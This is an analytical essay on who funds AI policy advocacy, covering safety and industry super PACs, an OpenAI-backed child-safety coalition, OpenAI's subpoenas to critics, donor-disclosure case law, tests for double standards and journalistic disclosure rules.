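FEC filings that April showed Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs. Since none of this could be Anthropic's money, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concludes that it all came from donors whose names aren't public. Public First Action said its policy is not to comment on its donors. The filings named six people who gave directly to the super PACs, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. The largest gift, $500,000, came from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who said that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard". Transformer agrees that the method is not unusual in Washington, but found no other AI group using it at the time.

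Anthropic's money can help the unnamed donors even when its use is restricted. People usually interpret the tax rule on 501(c)(4) groups to mean that less than half of their spending may support candidates, so each dollar of Anthropic's spent on public education lets a group spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections.

In July Anthropic gave another $20 million. This time the company itself announced the restriction and extended it to state and local elections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money directly to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*), which meant the public could learn his name.

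Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Even if that includes all of Anthropic's $40 million, about $23 million came from other donors. Amodei and Cohen together gave $1.5 million of that, and other named donors may account for part of the rest, but the Stanford Review found in October that Jobs and Democracy still got most of its money from within the network.

### Build American AI and the anonymous accounts

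In Leading the Future's network, the traceable money flows the other way, from the super PAC to the nonprofit. Leading the Future, which names its donors, had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Build American AI may have other donors it hasn't named. In April 2026, voters could therefore learn more about who paid for the industry's election advertising than about who paid for the safety network's.

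Voters can't always learn much from the names in Leading the Future's filings. The AI company Perplexity, which can't legally spend money on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI. OpenAI says that Greg Brockman and his wife gave in a personal capacity and that it has never funded Leading the Future or Build American AI. But Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter in June 2026. OpenAI again denied being a funder. Obsolete also quotes the New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer, who thinks companies like personal donations from executives because they can claim or disown the money as it suits them.

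Build American AI has also not been fully open about the source of some of its support. It described more than 500,000 people on its mailing list as "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that the group had recruited most of them through advertisements that cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or roughly a dollar a person. People who answer an advertisement may well mean what they sign, but the size of the list depends heavily on how much the group spent. Build American AI and Leading the Future did not answer Transformer's questions about the campaign.

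In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who had received an offer herself, reported in Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video spreading Build American AI's warnings about Chinese AI. In November Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, but one named Build American AI, which ties the group to that campaign but not to all the others.

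The most serious allegation comes from Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, which linked Build American AI to two X accounts that pretended to be enemies. (A sockpuppet is an online account whose owner pretends to be someone else.) One account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers. In October, around the time the group began campaigning publicly, the account started posting about AI and arguing with the other, "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about the technology. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day. Jonathan Doomer later posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman.

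If one organisation ran both accounts, it invented a violent opponent to discredit the real ones. The timing alone would not prove that. Tyler Johnston's stake in the story is also a reason to check his evidence. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that received one of OpenAI's subpoenas and has ties to Model Republic.

Johnston had earlier found that a contractor for Build American AI was using AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future had responded that an outside vendor used the platform without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor.

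### The child-safety coalition

In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced that it and OpenAI would merge their rival California ballot measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, so OpenAI's support for the measure itself was public. The measure would have required AI companies to work out which users were children and would have banned advertising aimed at them. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

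In March the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition emailed child-safety organisations across the country, asking them to endorse a set of policies. Several organisers later told the San Francisco Standard they hadn't known that OpenAI was behind the coalition. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it, according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, a summary of the Standard's report. At least two organisations withdrew. One organiser described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", though perhaps not outright lies. Josh Golin of the nonprofit FairPlay learned of OpenAI's role before joining and declined, because he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules on children.

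According to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, coalition members and an OpenAI executive told the Standard they were fighting for the country's strictest law on AI and child safety. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint about the emails. OpenAI has since endorsed a California bill, SB 1119, which it describes in a public statement as building on its work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

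The coalition acted as a front group towards the organisations it approached without naming its sponsor. They didn't know whose campaign they were joining, even if they could decide whether age checks were a good idea. This mattered because OpenAI had a lot at stake. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, reports that at least seven families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. EPIC and other groups asked OpenAI in March to withdraw the ballot measure, partly because they thought it would limit families' ability to sue. A child-safety group might have read the proposals more carefully if it had known they came from a defendant in those cases.

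### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left in 2018. He later started a competitor, xAI, and sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to organisations that had criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. In a US federal lawsuit, lawyers for either side can send a subpoena to someone outside the case without first asking the judge, although the recipient can object.

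At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas from OpenAI, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). In early August 2025, OpenAI served two on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, one addressed to the organisation and the other to him personally, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025). On the evening of 19 August, a man knocked on Johnston's door with another subpoena. Johnston was the only employee of the Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025).

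OpenAI asked for donor information and for every communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News' *OpenAI’s subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. It also asked for much that had no obvious connection to funding. Johnston said in an interview that the company wanted every text message and document he had about the restructuring, and an account of what he had told former employees, congressional offices and potential investors (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*). The demand also covered his communications with journalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

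OpenAI said it wanted to know whether its competitors were paying for or coordinating the criticism. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary complained that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine. He said Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, and that the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time of the lawsuit.

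The suspicion was more reasonable for Encode than for most of the others. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to stop the restructuring, and the judge had accepted the brief, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Particle News reports that the other six groups had no part in the lawsuit.

The recipients denied any link to Musk. Calvin said the documents OpenAI wanted from him did not exist, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Sues Nonprofits*. Johnston said the Midas Project was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so "if you asked a single time". He added that he had criticised Musk's xAI more harshly than OpenAI. The San Francisco Foundation, another recipient, said it was interested in OpenAI because the foundation is a philanthropy and OpenAI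 had built up enormous charitable assets.

Calvin also suspected a political motive, because Encode was campaigning for California's SB 53 when the subpoenas arrived. Kwon replied that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other rules.

The subpoenas harmed small organisations before any judge considered them. Johnston said insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after they read about the dispute. He suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation. OpenAI may not have expected this, since the brokers were reacting to news coverage, much of it sympathetic to Johnston. But an organisation with one employee can hardly pay lawyers to fight an overbroad demand, and OpenAI's lawyers would have known that.

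Some OpenAI employees criticised the company publicly. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. OpenAI complained about a reporter who had covered the subpoenas.

The courts have settled very little of this. On 29 August 2025 a magistrate judge temporarily blocked OpenAI from seeking more information about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any role Meta played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling put on hold one of the subjects OpenAI had asked the nonprofits about, but it didn't decide whether they had to answer their subpoenas. In April 2026 OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation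 Into Musk by California, Delaware*).

In May a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The jury found only that he had sued too late and did not consider whether his accusations were true, according to Banker's *OpenAI спечели делото срещу Илон Мъск* (2026). The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether Musk funded OpenAI's critics or whether OpenAI tried to intimidate them.

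### What the Supreme Court has decided

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, from the state for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered the NAACP to hand over the names and addresses of its Alabama members and fined it $100,000 when it refused. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the fine. Members whose names became public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence, so the order would have discouraged people from joining. Alabama said it needed the names to decide whether the NAACP had broken the registration law, but ordinary members' names had almost no bearing on that question.

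*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection to donors who might have nothing to fear. California required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general the names of their largest donors. The state promised to keep the lists confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The Supreme Court struck down the rule, six to three. It found that California collected names from tens of thousands of charities but hardly ever used them to detect fraud, and that it could have asked only the charities it was investigating. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that a charity should first have to show that disclosure would endanger its donors.

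Both decisions limit what a government can demand, but critics of a company may need protection from the company's lawyers too. In 2010 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states considered this problem in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, a case about California's ban on same-sex marriage. Opponents of the ban had demanded internal messages from the campaign that promoted it. The court held that if a demand would discourage people from taking part in politics, the side making it must show that the documents are highly relevant and not available elsewhere. OpenAI's questions about payments from Musk might have met that test, but its demand for everything Johnston had told congressional offices would have been less likely to.

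The Court has treated elections differently. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the justices split five to four over company spending on election advertising, but eight of the nine upheld rules requiring advertisers to identify themselves and report who funds the advertisements. The majority reasoned that disclosure helps voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". A group can still ask for an exemption if it shows a reasonable probability that its donors would face threats or reprisals. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter on disclosure, thought this protected donors too little. He pointed out that opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage had used public records to find and harass donors to the campaign for it.

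The majority expected voters to be able to find out who was paying, but they often can't when a 501(c)(4) group funds a super PAC. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules to close such gaps, but argues that the real solution is to overturn the right to spend without limit. Enforcement is also weak. The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, and *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that four of its six seats were vacant in October 2026.

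### When the public should know

Voters have the strongest claim to know who the donors are. They can't question an advertisement, they have to decide by a fixed date, and the winner may know who helped even if voters don't. This makes Public First Action's transfers to super PACs hard to defend, although they are legal. Its donors could have given to the super PACs directly, as Leike and Cohen did.

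A law could require more openness without exposing everyone who gives to a nonprofit. Arizona voters approved such a law in 2022 for elections in their state. Large campaign spenders must name the original source of any contribution above $5,000, however many organisations it has passed through. They must first notify the donors, who can stay anonymous by refusing to let their money be used for campaigning. A similar federal rule would identify the people behind the $5.5 million but let a donor who imposed Anthropic's restriction stay private. Opponents have challenged the Arizona law in court, arguing that it violates donors' privacy.

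Public First's donors might reasonably fear reprisals, given the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism. But they would need evidence of harassment to get an exemption from disclosure, and a wealthy donor can usually withstand hostility better than an Alabama schoolteacher could in 1956. There is a better case for exempting small donors. Shultz searched FEC records for Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and found a $35 gift to Bernie Sanders from 2016, when Brown listed himself as not employed. A gift that small doesn't buy influence over a senator, so a higher reporting threshold would protect donors like him without hiding those who give enough to gain influence.

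Groups that publish arguments but stay out of elections have a stronger case for keeping their donors private, because readers can check many of those arguments. Readers can also allow for a group's refusal to name its donors if the group is open about it, but they can't if the group pretends to be someone else. The child-safety coalition's emails and the sockpuppet accounts, if Build American AI ran them, are objectionable because they misled people about who was speaking, and donor privacy doesn't excuse that. An organisation that asks others for an endorsement should tell them who founded and funds it, even if no law requires it to publish a list of donors.

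It also matters who is asking, because a disclosure law covers everyone who does the same kind of spending, whereas a company in a lawsuit chooses whom to question and may choose its critics. OpenAI still had a legitimate question for Encode about its funding. Federal appeals courts similarly require outsiders who file briefs, in general, to state whether a party to the case helped write or pay for them. OpenAI could have asked each group whether Musk or Meta had given it money, and demanded payment records if it had grounds to doubt the answer.

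## How to test for a double standard

A double standard means treating two cases differently when there is no relevant difference between them. Someone who distrusts a report because Google paid for it, but trusts one that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation paid for, may be applying a double standard or may have a good reason. *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) gives an everyday example of a good reason. A father sends his child to bed at 7:30 because everyone needs a good night's sleep, and the child complains that the father stays up much later. The complaint fails because young children need more sleep than adults, but the child didn't know that, and the father now has a chance to explain it. People who judge two funded speakers differently should also be able to explain why.

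### The swap test

A simple check is to keep the facts about the funding the same, reverse the policy position, and ask whether the verdict changes. If it does, the objection was to the position rather than the funding.

Horizon, for example, pays the salaries of congressional fellows with money from a donor who worries about catastrophic risk. Suppose another nonprofit depended on a donor who thought AI laws were a mistake, and placed fellows in the same Senate offices on the same terms. Someone who would object to one programme but not the other is judging the donor's opinions.

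The test is easy to get wrong because reversing the position can also change who gains. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen's firm has invested billions of dollars in AI start-ups, so he probably gains if Congress leaves the industry alone. If he paid for a campaign for strict rules, he would probably be spending against his own interest, and people would be right to judge that campaign differently. A fair test therefore swaps in a funder who gains from the opposite policy. For example, anyone who thinks Dan Hendrycks should have disclosed his stake in Gray Swan before testifying for SB 1047 should expect the same of a witness against the bill who owned part of a start-up that the bill would have cost money.

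The test looks for a conflict between what people say and what they would say if the facts were different. Anderson, Aikin and colleagues call this subjunctive inconsistency in *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*. Nobody can observe what a person would have said, so the accused can always deny the inconsistency. The test therefore works best on one's own judgements, or when the opposite case has really happened.

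itbb uses a version that changes the industry instead of the position. It concerns SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices. If an early investor in a drug company funded the institute that evaluated its drug, itbb argues, the institute would have to disclose the conflict even if its evaluations were critical. SaferAI has issued three downgrades, so it isn't simply being friendly, but it publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. The comparison is a good argument for such a policy.

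### Five relevant differences

Five questions pick out differences that can justify treating one funded speaker more cautiously than another:

1. Does the funder profit if the policy passes? A funder who does has a reason to pay for the argument whether or not it is sound.
2. What share of the budget does the funder provide? A group can afford to offend a donor who gives 5 per cent of its income.
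3. Does the funder control the output, for example by choosing the director or approving reports?
4. Did the speaker disclose the tie?
5. Can the audience check the claim without trusting the speaker?

The table applies them to three actors with industry backing and then to three with philanthropic funding. Public First belongs in neither group, because its largest known donor is an AI company and many of its other donors are anonymous.

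| Actor | Does the funder profit? | Share of budget | Control over output | Disclosed? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Probably | Nearly all, from two sets of donors | Disputed | Yes, to the FEC | Partly |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Unclear | Unknown | High, since OpenAI's lawyers founded it | Not in its emails | Mostly |
| Social media researchers with company ties | Depends on the finding | Varies | None shown | Often not | Partly |
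| Center for AI Safety | Unclear | Nearly half, in 2022–23 | None shown | Yes, for its main grants | Bills yes, forecasts no |
| Horizon fellows | Unclear | Large | Little, by Horizon's account | Mostly | Hardly |
| METR | Indirectly, if at all | Perhaps 14 per cent, through RAND | None shown for donors, but Anthropic can redact | Mostly | Partly |

The first column is hardest to fill in for the philanthropic groups. Moskovitz's foundation probably owns Anthropic shares, but nobody can say whether "regulation" in general would make them more valuable. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed the release of new models. A licence that only the leading companies could afford might raise profits instead. The answer depends on the rule, so the same organisation could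 get a "no" for a pause campaign and a "perhaps" for a licensing campaign. The column is also hard to fill in for OpenAI's child-safety coalition, because its ballot measure would have banned some advertising but, in its critics' view, also limited lawsuits.

Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave Leading the Future a combined $50 million, Reuters reports, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million. If all of this went to the group's main committee, it made up about 99 per cent of the $75.98 million the committee had taken in by mid-October. The Center for AI Safety's funding looks less concentrated, with nearly half its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 coming from Open Philanthropy, according to itbb.

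Who controls Leading the Future is less clear. Nathan Leamer, who runs its nonprofit arm, said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with its two leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The group says that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make the decisions. Transformer also reports that some people in AI policy circles believe OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, picked Vlasto for the job. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI says that Lehane advised the group when it was starting up and is not involved now. The dispute may not matter much, because donors who supply two-thirds of a group's budget can usually influence it without giving instructions.

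The last column depends on what the actor says and to whom. Outsiders can't easily check a fellow's private advice to a senator because they never see it. Leading the Future's advertisements are public, but the Los Angeles Times reports that they focus on subjects such as immigration and may not mention AI. A voter could check every statement in such an advertisement and still not learn what its sponsors want.

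Even arguments that readers can check need some care, because a reader can test each step and still miss the downsides of AI that the argument leaves out. Open Questions Blog's *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* mocks the idea of rejecting a sound argument because its author has a grant from Anthropic, but it also warns that AI companies could recruit philosophers to understate AI's downsides or inflate its benefits.

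No actor is best or worst in every column. Leading the Future probably has the most self-interested donors of the six, yet it discloses them better than OpenAI's coalition did. Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because their importance varies with the task. Disclosure matters most for an advertisement just before an election, while control matters most for an evaluator.

### Profit and belief as motives

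People who think industry money deserves more suspicion often point to motive. A company gains if the public believes its products need little regulation, even if that belief is false. A donor who fears a catastrophe has no similar reason to want a false answer. If the danger turned out to be small, she could spend the money on malaria instead. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* adds that AI companies have an incentive to prefer safety measures that improve their own finances. The fund also has an interest, since it is arguing for funders like itself, but its description of the companies' incentive is hard to dispute.

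The evidence also favours this side. Researchers have measured the funding effect for commercial sponsors many times, and have studied donors' convictions much less.

The argument from spending is weaker. Companies spend far more on lobbying, but Public First spent at least as much on the 2026 elections as Leading the Future did. In February, Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million, while Public First hoped to raise $50 million. Total spending shows how easily one side can drown out the other, but it doesn't make an individual speaker less reliable, because a $50,000 grant puts the same pressure on an analyst however much her funder spends elsewhere.

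The opposing view is that a donor with strong convictions can do more damage to a field than a company with something to sell. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that Open Philanthropy's grants allowed it "to express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". They also cite a criticism of AI safety as a "near-monoculture", but they trace this partly to the rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning, who shaped the field before Open Philanthropy began funding it heavily.

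Campos and Schiff's most useful point is that grantmakers have no past extinctions to learn from, so they rely on indirect signs of success, which they often choose based on what they already believe about AI. A donor who is wrong could spend decades funding work that seems to confirm her view. AI companies' predictions about the cost of a law are no easier to test until it passes.

People funded by safety donors disagree about strategy. Campos and Schiff describe disputes about whether to pause AI development and whether OpenAI and Anthropic have done more harm than good. Some people in the field think Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI increased the danger by speeding up AI. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. But most people in these disputes already agree that the danger is serious, and that is the belief a donor could spread by choosing whom to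 fund.

Like the AI safety field, the super PAC Leading the Future depends on a few donors, according to its accounts. This dependence probably does more harm in research than in campaigning, because readers of research want a second opinion from someone who doesn't depend on the same donor, while people don't expect second opinions from super PACs.

Some safety donors also own AI shares, so they have both motives. In the forum discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one funder defends owning the shares by saying that more wealth means more philanthropy, which is needed more if AI progresses faster. The shares then work like insurance, paying out when the money would be most useful. They are also a reason to worry that the donor's grantees will go easy on Anthropic, but a poor reason to think that donors invented the danger to make money.

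Funders motivated by belief and funders motivated by profit can support the same work. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that criticises the attention given to superintelligence, notes that both OpenAI and Open Philanthropy have funded research on aligning advanced AI.

A funder's profit motive is a stronger reason to doubt a particular claim than a philanthropic motive is, because it gives the funder a reason to promote claims it knows are false. But the lack of a profit motive is a poor reason to exempt philanthropists from scrutiny, since a sincere donor can still shift a field by choosing whom to fund.

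### Inconsistent uses on both sides

*Follow the Power*, a newsletter article by amuse on X, defends David Sacks and applies the follow-the-money argument to safety groups. It lists grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, including $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, whose leaders helped spread Jacob Coxon's resignation message. Jaan Tallinn, who backs the fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. The article concedes that no document shows him directing a post, but still concludes that when such groups demand rules, people should ask about "their independence before asking about their model of the future".

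If people should ask about a speaker's financial interests before listening to their arguments, they should have asked about Sacks's more than 400 technology investments before listening to his views on state AI laws. Sacks, who attacks a "Doomer Industrial Complex", defended his own holdings by pointing to his sales and waivers. His role also differed from Encode's in a way that counts against him, because he was advising the president on the government's behalf, while Encode is openly an advocate.

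One section of Andreessen's *AI Will Save the World* (2023) is called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI", after Bruce Yandle's model in which some people support a law for moral reasons and others because they profit from it. Andreessen's own investment firm published the essay. Anyone who looks for commercial motives among supporters of regulation should also look for them among investors who would profit without it.

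Critics of safety groups can also apply the disclosure test unevenly. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) attacks Humans First, which calls itself a conservative movement, for its origins. Incorporation records list staff of the Center for AI Safety as its first employees, and the Center lent it start-up money. It is reasonable to tell readers this, but the article also reproduces posts from the Innovation Council, which supports Donald Trump's AI plan. A related group, Innovation Council Action, is a 501(c)(4) that doesn't reveal its donors, according to Transformer. Readers who care who started Humans First should also want to know who funds the Innovation Council.

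Public First Action has been inconsistent in the other direction. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told Transformer that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy" the election. By then his own group was passing unnamed donors' money to its super PACs, while Leading the Future named its main donors. Public First Action could reply that its donors want safety rather than profit, which would be a relevant difference, but nobody can confirm it without knowing who the donors are.

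The group also asks AI companies to be more transparent. Transformer acknowledges that a company that hides a model's dangers could do far more harm than a campaign that hides its donors. It still thinks the group's attacks on Leading the Future lose much of their force, because in both cases the public needs a way to check what powerful organisations are doing.

Individual writers on the safety side do this as well. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* ends with the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that people struggle to understand whatever they are paid not to understand. The remark applies equally to a safety researcher whose job would disappear if AI turned out to be harmless. It barely weakens the article, which has already answered Andreessen on the merits. He had pointed out that AI is spreading because people find it valuable, and Nonzero replies that this is how a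 few companies could gain too much power.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) complains about critics who trace funding and conclude that AI risks are imaginary. He then attributes much of the backlash to industry insiders with "less-than-pure motivations". He comes closer than most to passing the swap test, since he accepts that many well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

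Both sides also think the press goes easy on their opponents. Johnston says the industry's part in the backlash has received little attention, while amuse on X says news coverage skipped Sacks's questions about Coxon. A researcher could test these complaints by collecting news articles that quote AI policy groups and counting how often the articles name each group's funders. There seems to be no such published study, so neither complaint has much evidence.

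### "You are funded too"

Amy Kremer, a Republican activist, became chair of Humans First in 2026. She warned that the "same Big Tech billionaires" who had silenced conservatives now wanted "unfettered power" to develop dangerous AI. The Dossier replied that such a billionaire was behind her own organisation, since the Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving. Logicians call this kind of reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too".

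The reply is a good objection to part of what Kremer said. If a billionaire's money discredits a campaign, it discredits hers too. She could answer that she objects to what the other billionaires want, but then she would have to defend her view of AI without appealing to anyone's wealth. The reply doesn't rebut the claim that technology companies are seeking dangerous power, which could be true even if a billionaire paid every one of their critics.

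Aikin says that a charge of double standards bears on whether to trust the speaker, not directly on whether the speaker's claim is acceptable. In *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, Lumer (2011) similarly summarises the traditional view that such replies are a legitimate request for coherence but not a good argument. If an industry group answers a question about its investors by pointing to Moskovitz, it gives its audience a reason to be careful about a second organisation, but its own investors still stand to gain.

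"You are funded too" is a better reply when someone has compared the two sides' funding. If a campaigner says "trust us, because the other side is bought", the reply removes the advantage she claimed. It can also show that nobody could follow her rule about whom to trust, which Aikin treats as a separate use of arguments from hypocrisy. A rule against listening to anyone whose funder has a stake or a strong opinion would exclude most people who work on AI policy full time, probably including the person who proposed it.

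The charge against Greg Brockman is that he is insincere. In September 2026 he signed a White House agreement on OpenAI's behalf, promising to work with independent auditors, and other OpenAI executives were calling for federal safety rules. But he had also helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group that opposes Leading the Future, said that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation".

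Aikin argues that hypocrisy counts against someone's sincerity only if their words and actions concern similar circumstances, occur close together and reflect a habit. Brockman made his donation and signed the agreement fairly close together, but the agreement was voluntary, and a person can consistently promise to accept auditors while opposing laws that would require them. He also backed out of giving a second $25 million. The donation is a reason to ask which binding rules he would support. Scientific American warns that accusations of hypocrisy tend to cut short any examination of what the accused said, and Congress could spend a long time debating Brockman's sincerity without deciding whether AI developers need outside audits.

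## What journalistic ethics require to be disclosed

Most people hear about AI policy groups through the news, so reporters often decide whether the public learns who pays for them. Codes of ethics guide these decisions, though they go into more detail about the interests of journalists and publishers than about those of the people they quote. The codes combine four duties:

- **Avoid the conflict.** A reporter who owns Nvidia shares leaves stories about Nvidia to a colleague.
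- **Disclose it.** A newspaper that sells articles to an AI company mentions the deal when it covers that company.
- **Keep funders out of editorial decisions.** A foundation that pays for a reporter has no say in what she writes.
- **Tell readers what stake a source has.** A story that quotes a lobbyist names her client.

A newsroom can meet one of these duties and fail another. It could name every donor but let one of them choose the headlines, or have no conflicts of its own but quote an OpenAI consultant as an independent expert.

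The best-known American code belongs to the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ). In October 2026 its members approved the first revision in 12 years, with 93 per cent in favour, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The revision covers the transparency of sources, among other subjects, and keeps the code's four principles, including "Act Independently". Many newsrooms' rules still resemble the previous version, the *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014).

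### Avoiding a conflict

The 2014 SPJ code told journalists to avoid conflicts of interest, "real or perceived", and to refuse gifts, fees, free travel and special treatment. News organisations are often more specific. Reuters' *Standards & Values*, an undated handbook, tells journalists not to report on or edit stories about companies in which they or their immediate family have an interest. A Reuters reporter whose husband owned shares in Anthropic therefore couldn't cover the company, even if she disclosed the shares to readers. The New York Times bars staff from owning shares in companies or industries they regularly cover, and the BBC requires its staff to declare personal interests that could conflict with their work.

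Some rules apply even if no money is involved. The New York Times' *Ethical Journalism* (2024) allows staff to vote but not to campaign for or endorse "efforts to enact legislation". A Times reporter would break this rule by publicly endorsing either SB 53 or a bill to cancel state AI laws. The Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) leaves more to judgement. It encourages employees to take part in civic life but prohibits anything that could compromise their ability to report fairly.

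These rules restrict what journalists do in public, not what they believe. A reporter can privately think that advanced AI could kill everyone, or that the danger is absurd, without breaking them. This is a sensible way to deal with the medical ethicists' dispute over non-financial interests, since an editor can find out whether a reporter signed an open letter but can't measure her convictions.

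Reuters also says that regularly spending a lot of leisure time with sources can create a conflict, and suggests that journalists ask whether they would be comfortable spending as much time with someone on the other side of the issue. A reporter who sees AI safety researchers every weekend might ask whether she would do the same with Meta lobbyists. Reuters journalists must tell a manager about any romantic or family tie to a source. If outside activities make a journalist look biased, Reuters may move them to other duties, which is a form of recusal.

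### Disclosing what remains

The codes differ on who should learn about a conflict. One of Reuters' ten "hallmarks" is that journalists disclose conflicts to a manager, who can then assign someone else, but readers don't necessarily find out. Under the 2014 SPJ code, journalists were supposed to disclose unavoidable conflicts and, separately, to explain their ethical choices to their audiences.

Public disclosure matters most for the publisher's interests, because a reporter can sell her shares but can't change who owns her employer. The New York Times' *Ethical Journalism* (2015) recognises that relationships with advertisers, advocacy groups and the newspaper's parent company can create conflicts. Reuters has detailed rules for covering its owner, Thomson Reuters. Journalists who quote an official or analyst from Thomson Reuters or an affiliate must identify the company as part of Thomson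 Reuters. A story about the company must include a comment from its spokesman, and senior editors must see the story before publication. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, so these rules could easily apply to a story about AI regulation.

Rules on outside funding are stricter for nonprofit newsrooms, which depend on donors. The Institute for Nonprofit News, an association of several hundred American newsrooms, requires members to name publicly everyone who gives them $5,000 or more in a year. Members may accept anonymous gifts only for general support and with safeguards to ensure that they spend the money independently. The 501(c)(4) groups that these newsrooms investigate can usually keep even a $5 million donor private.

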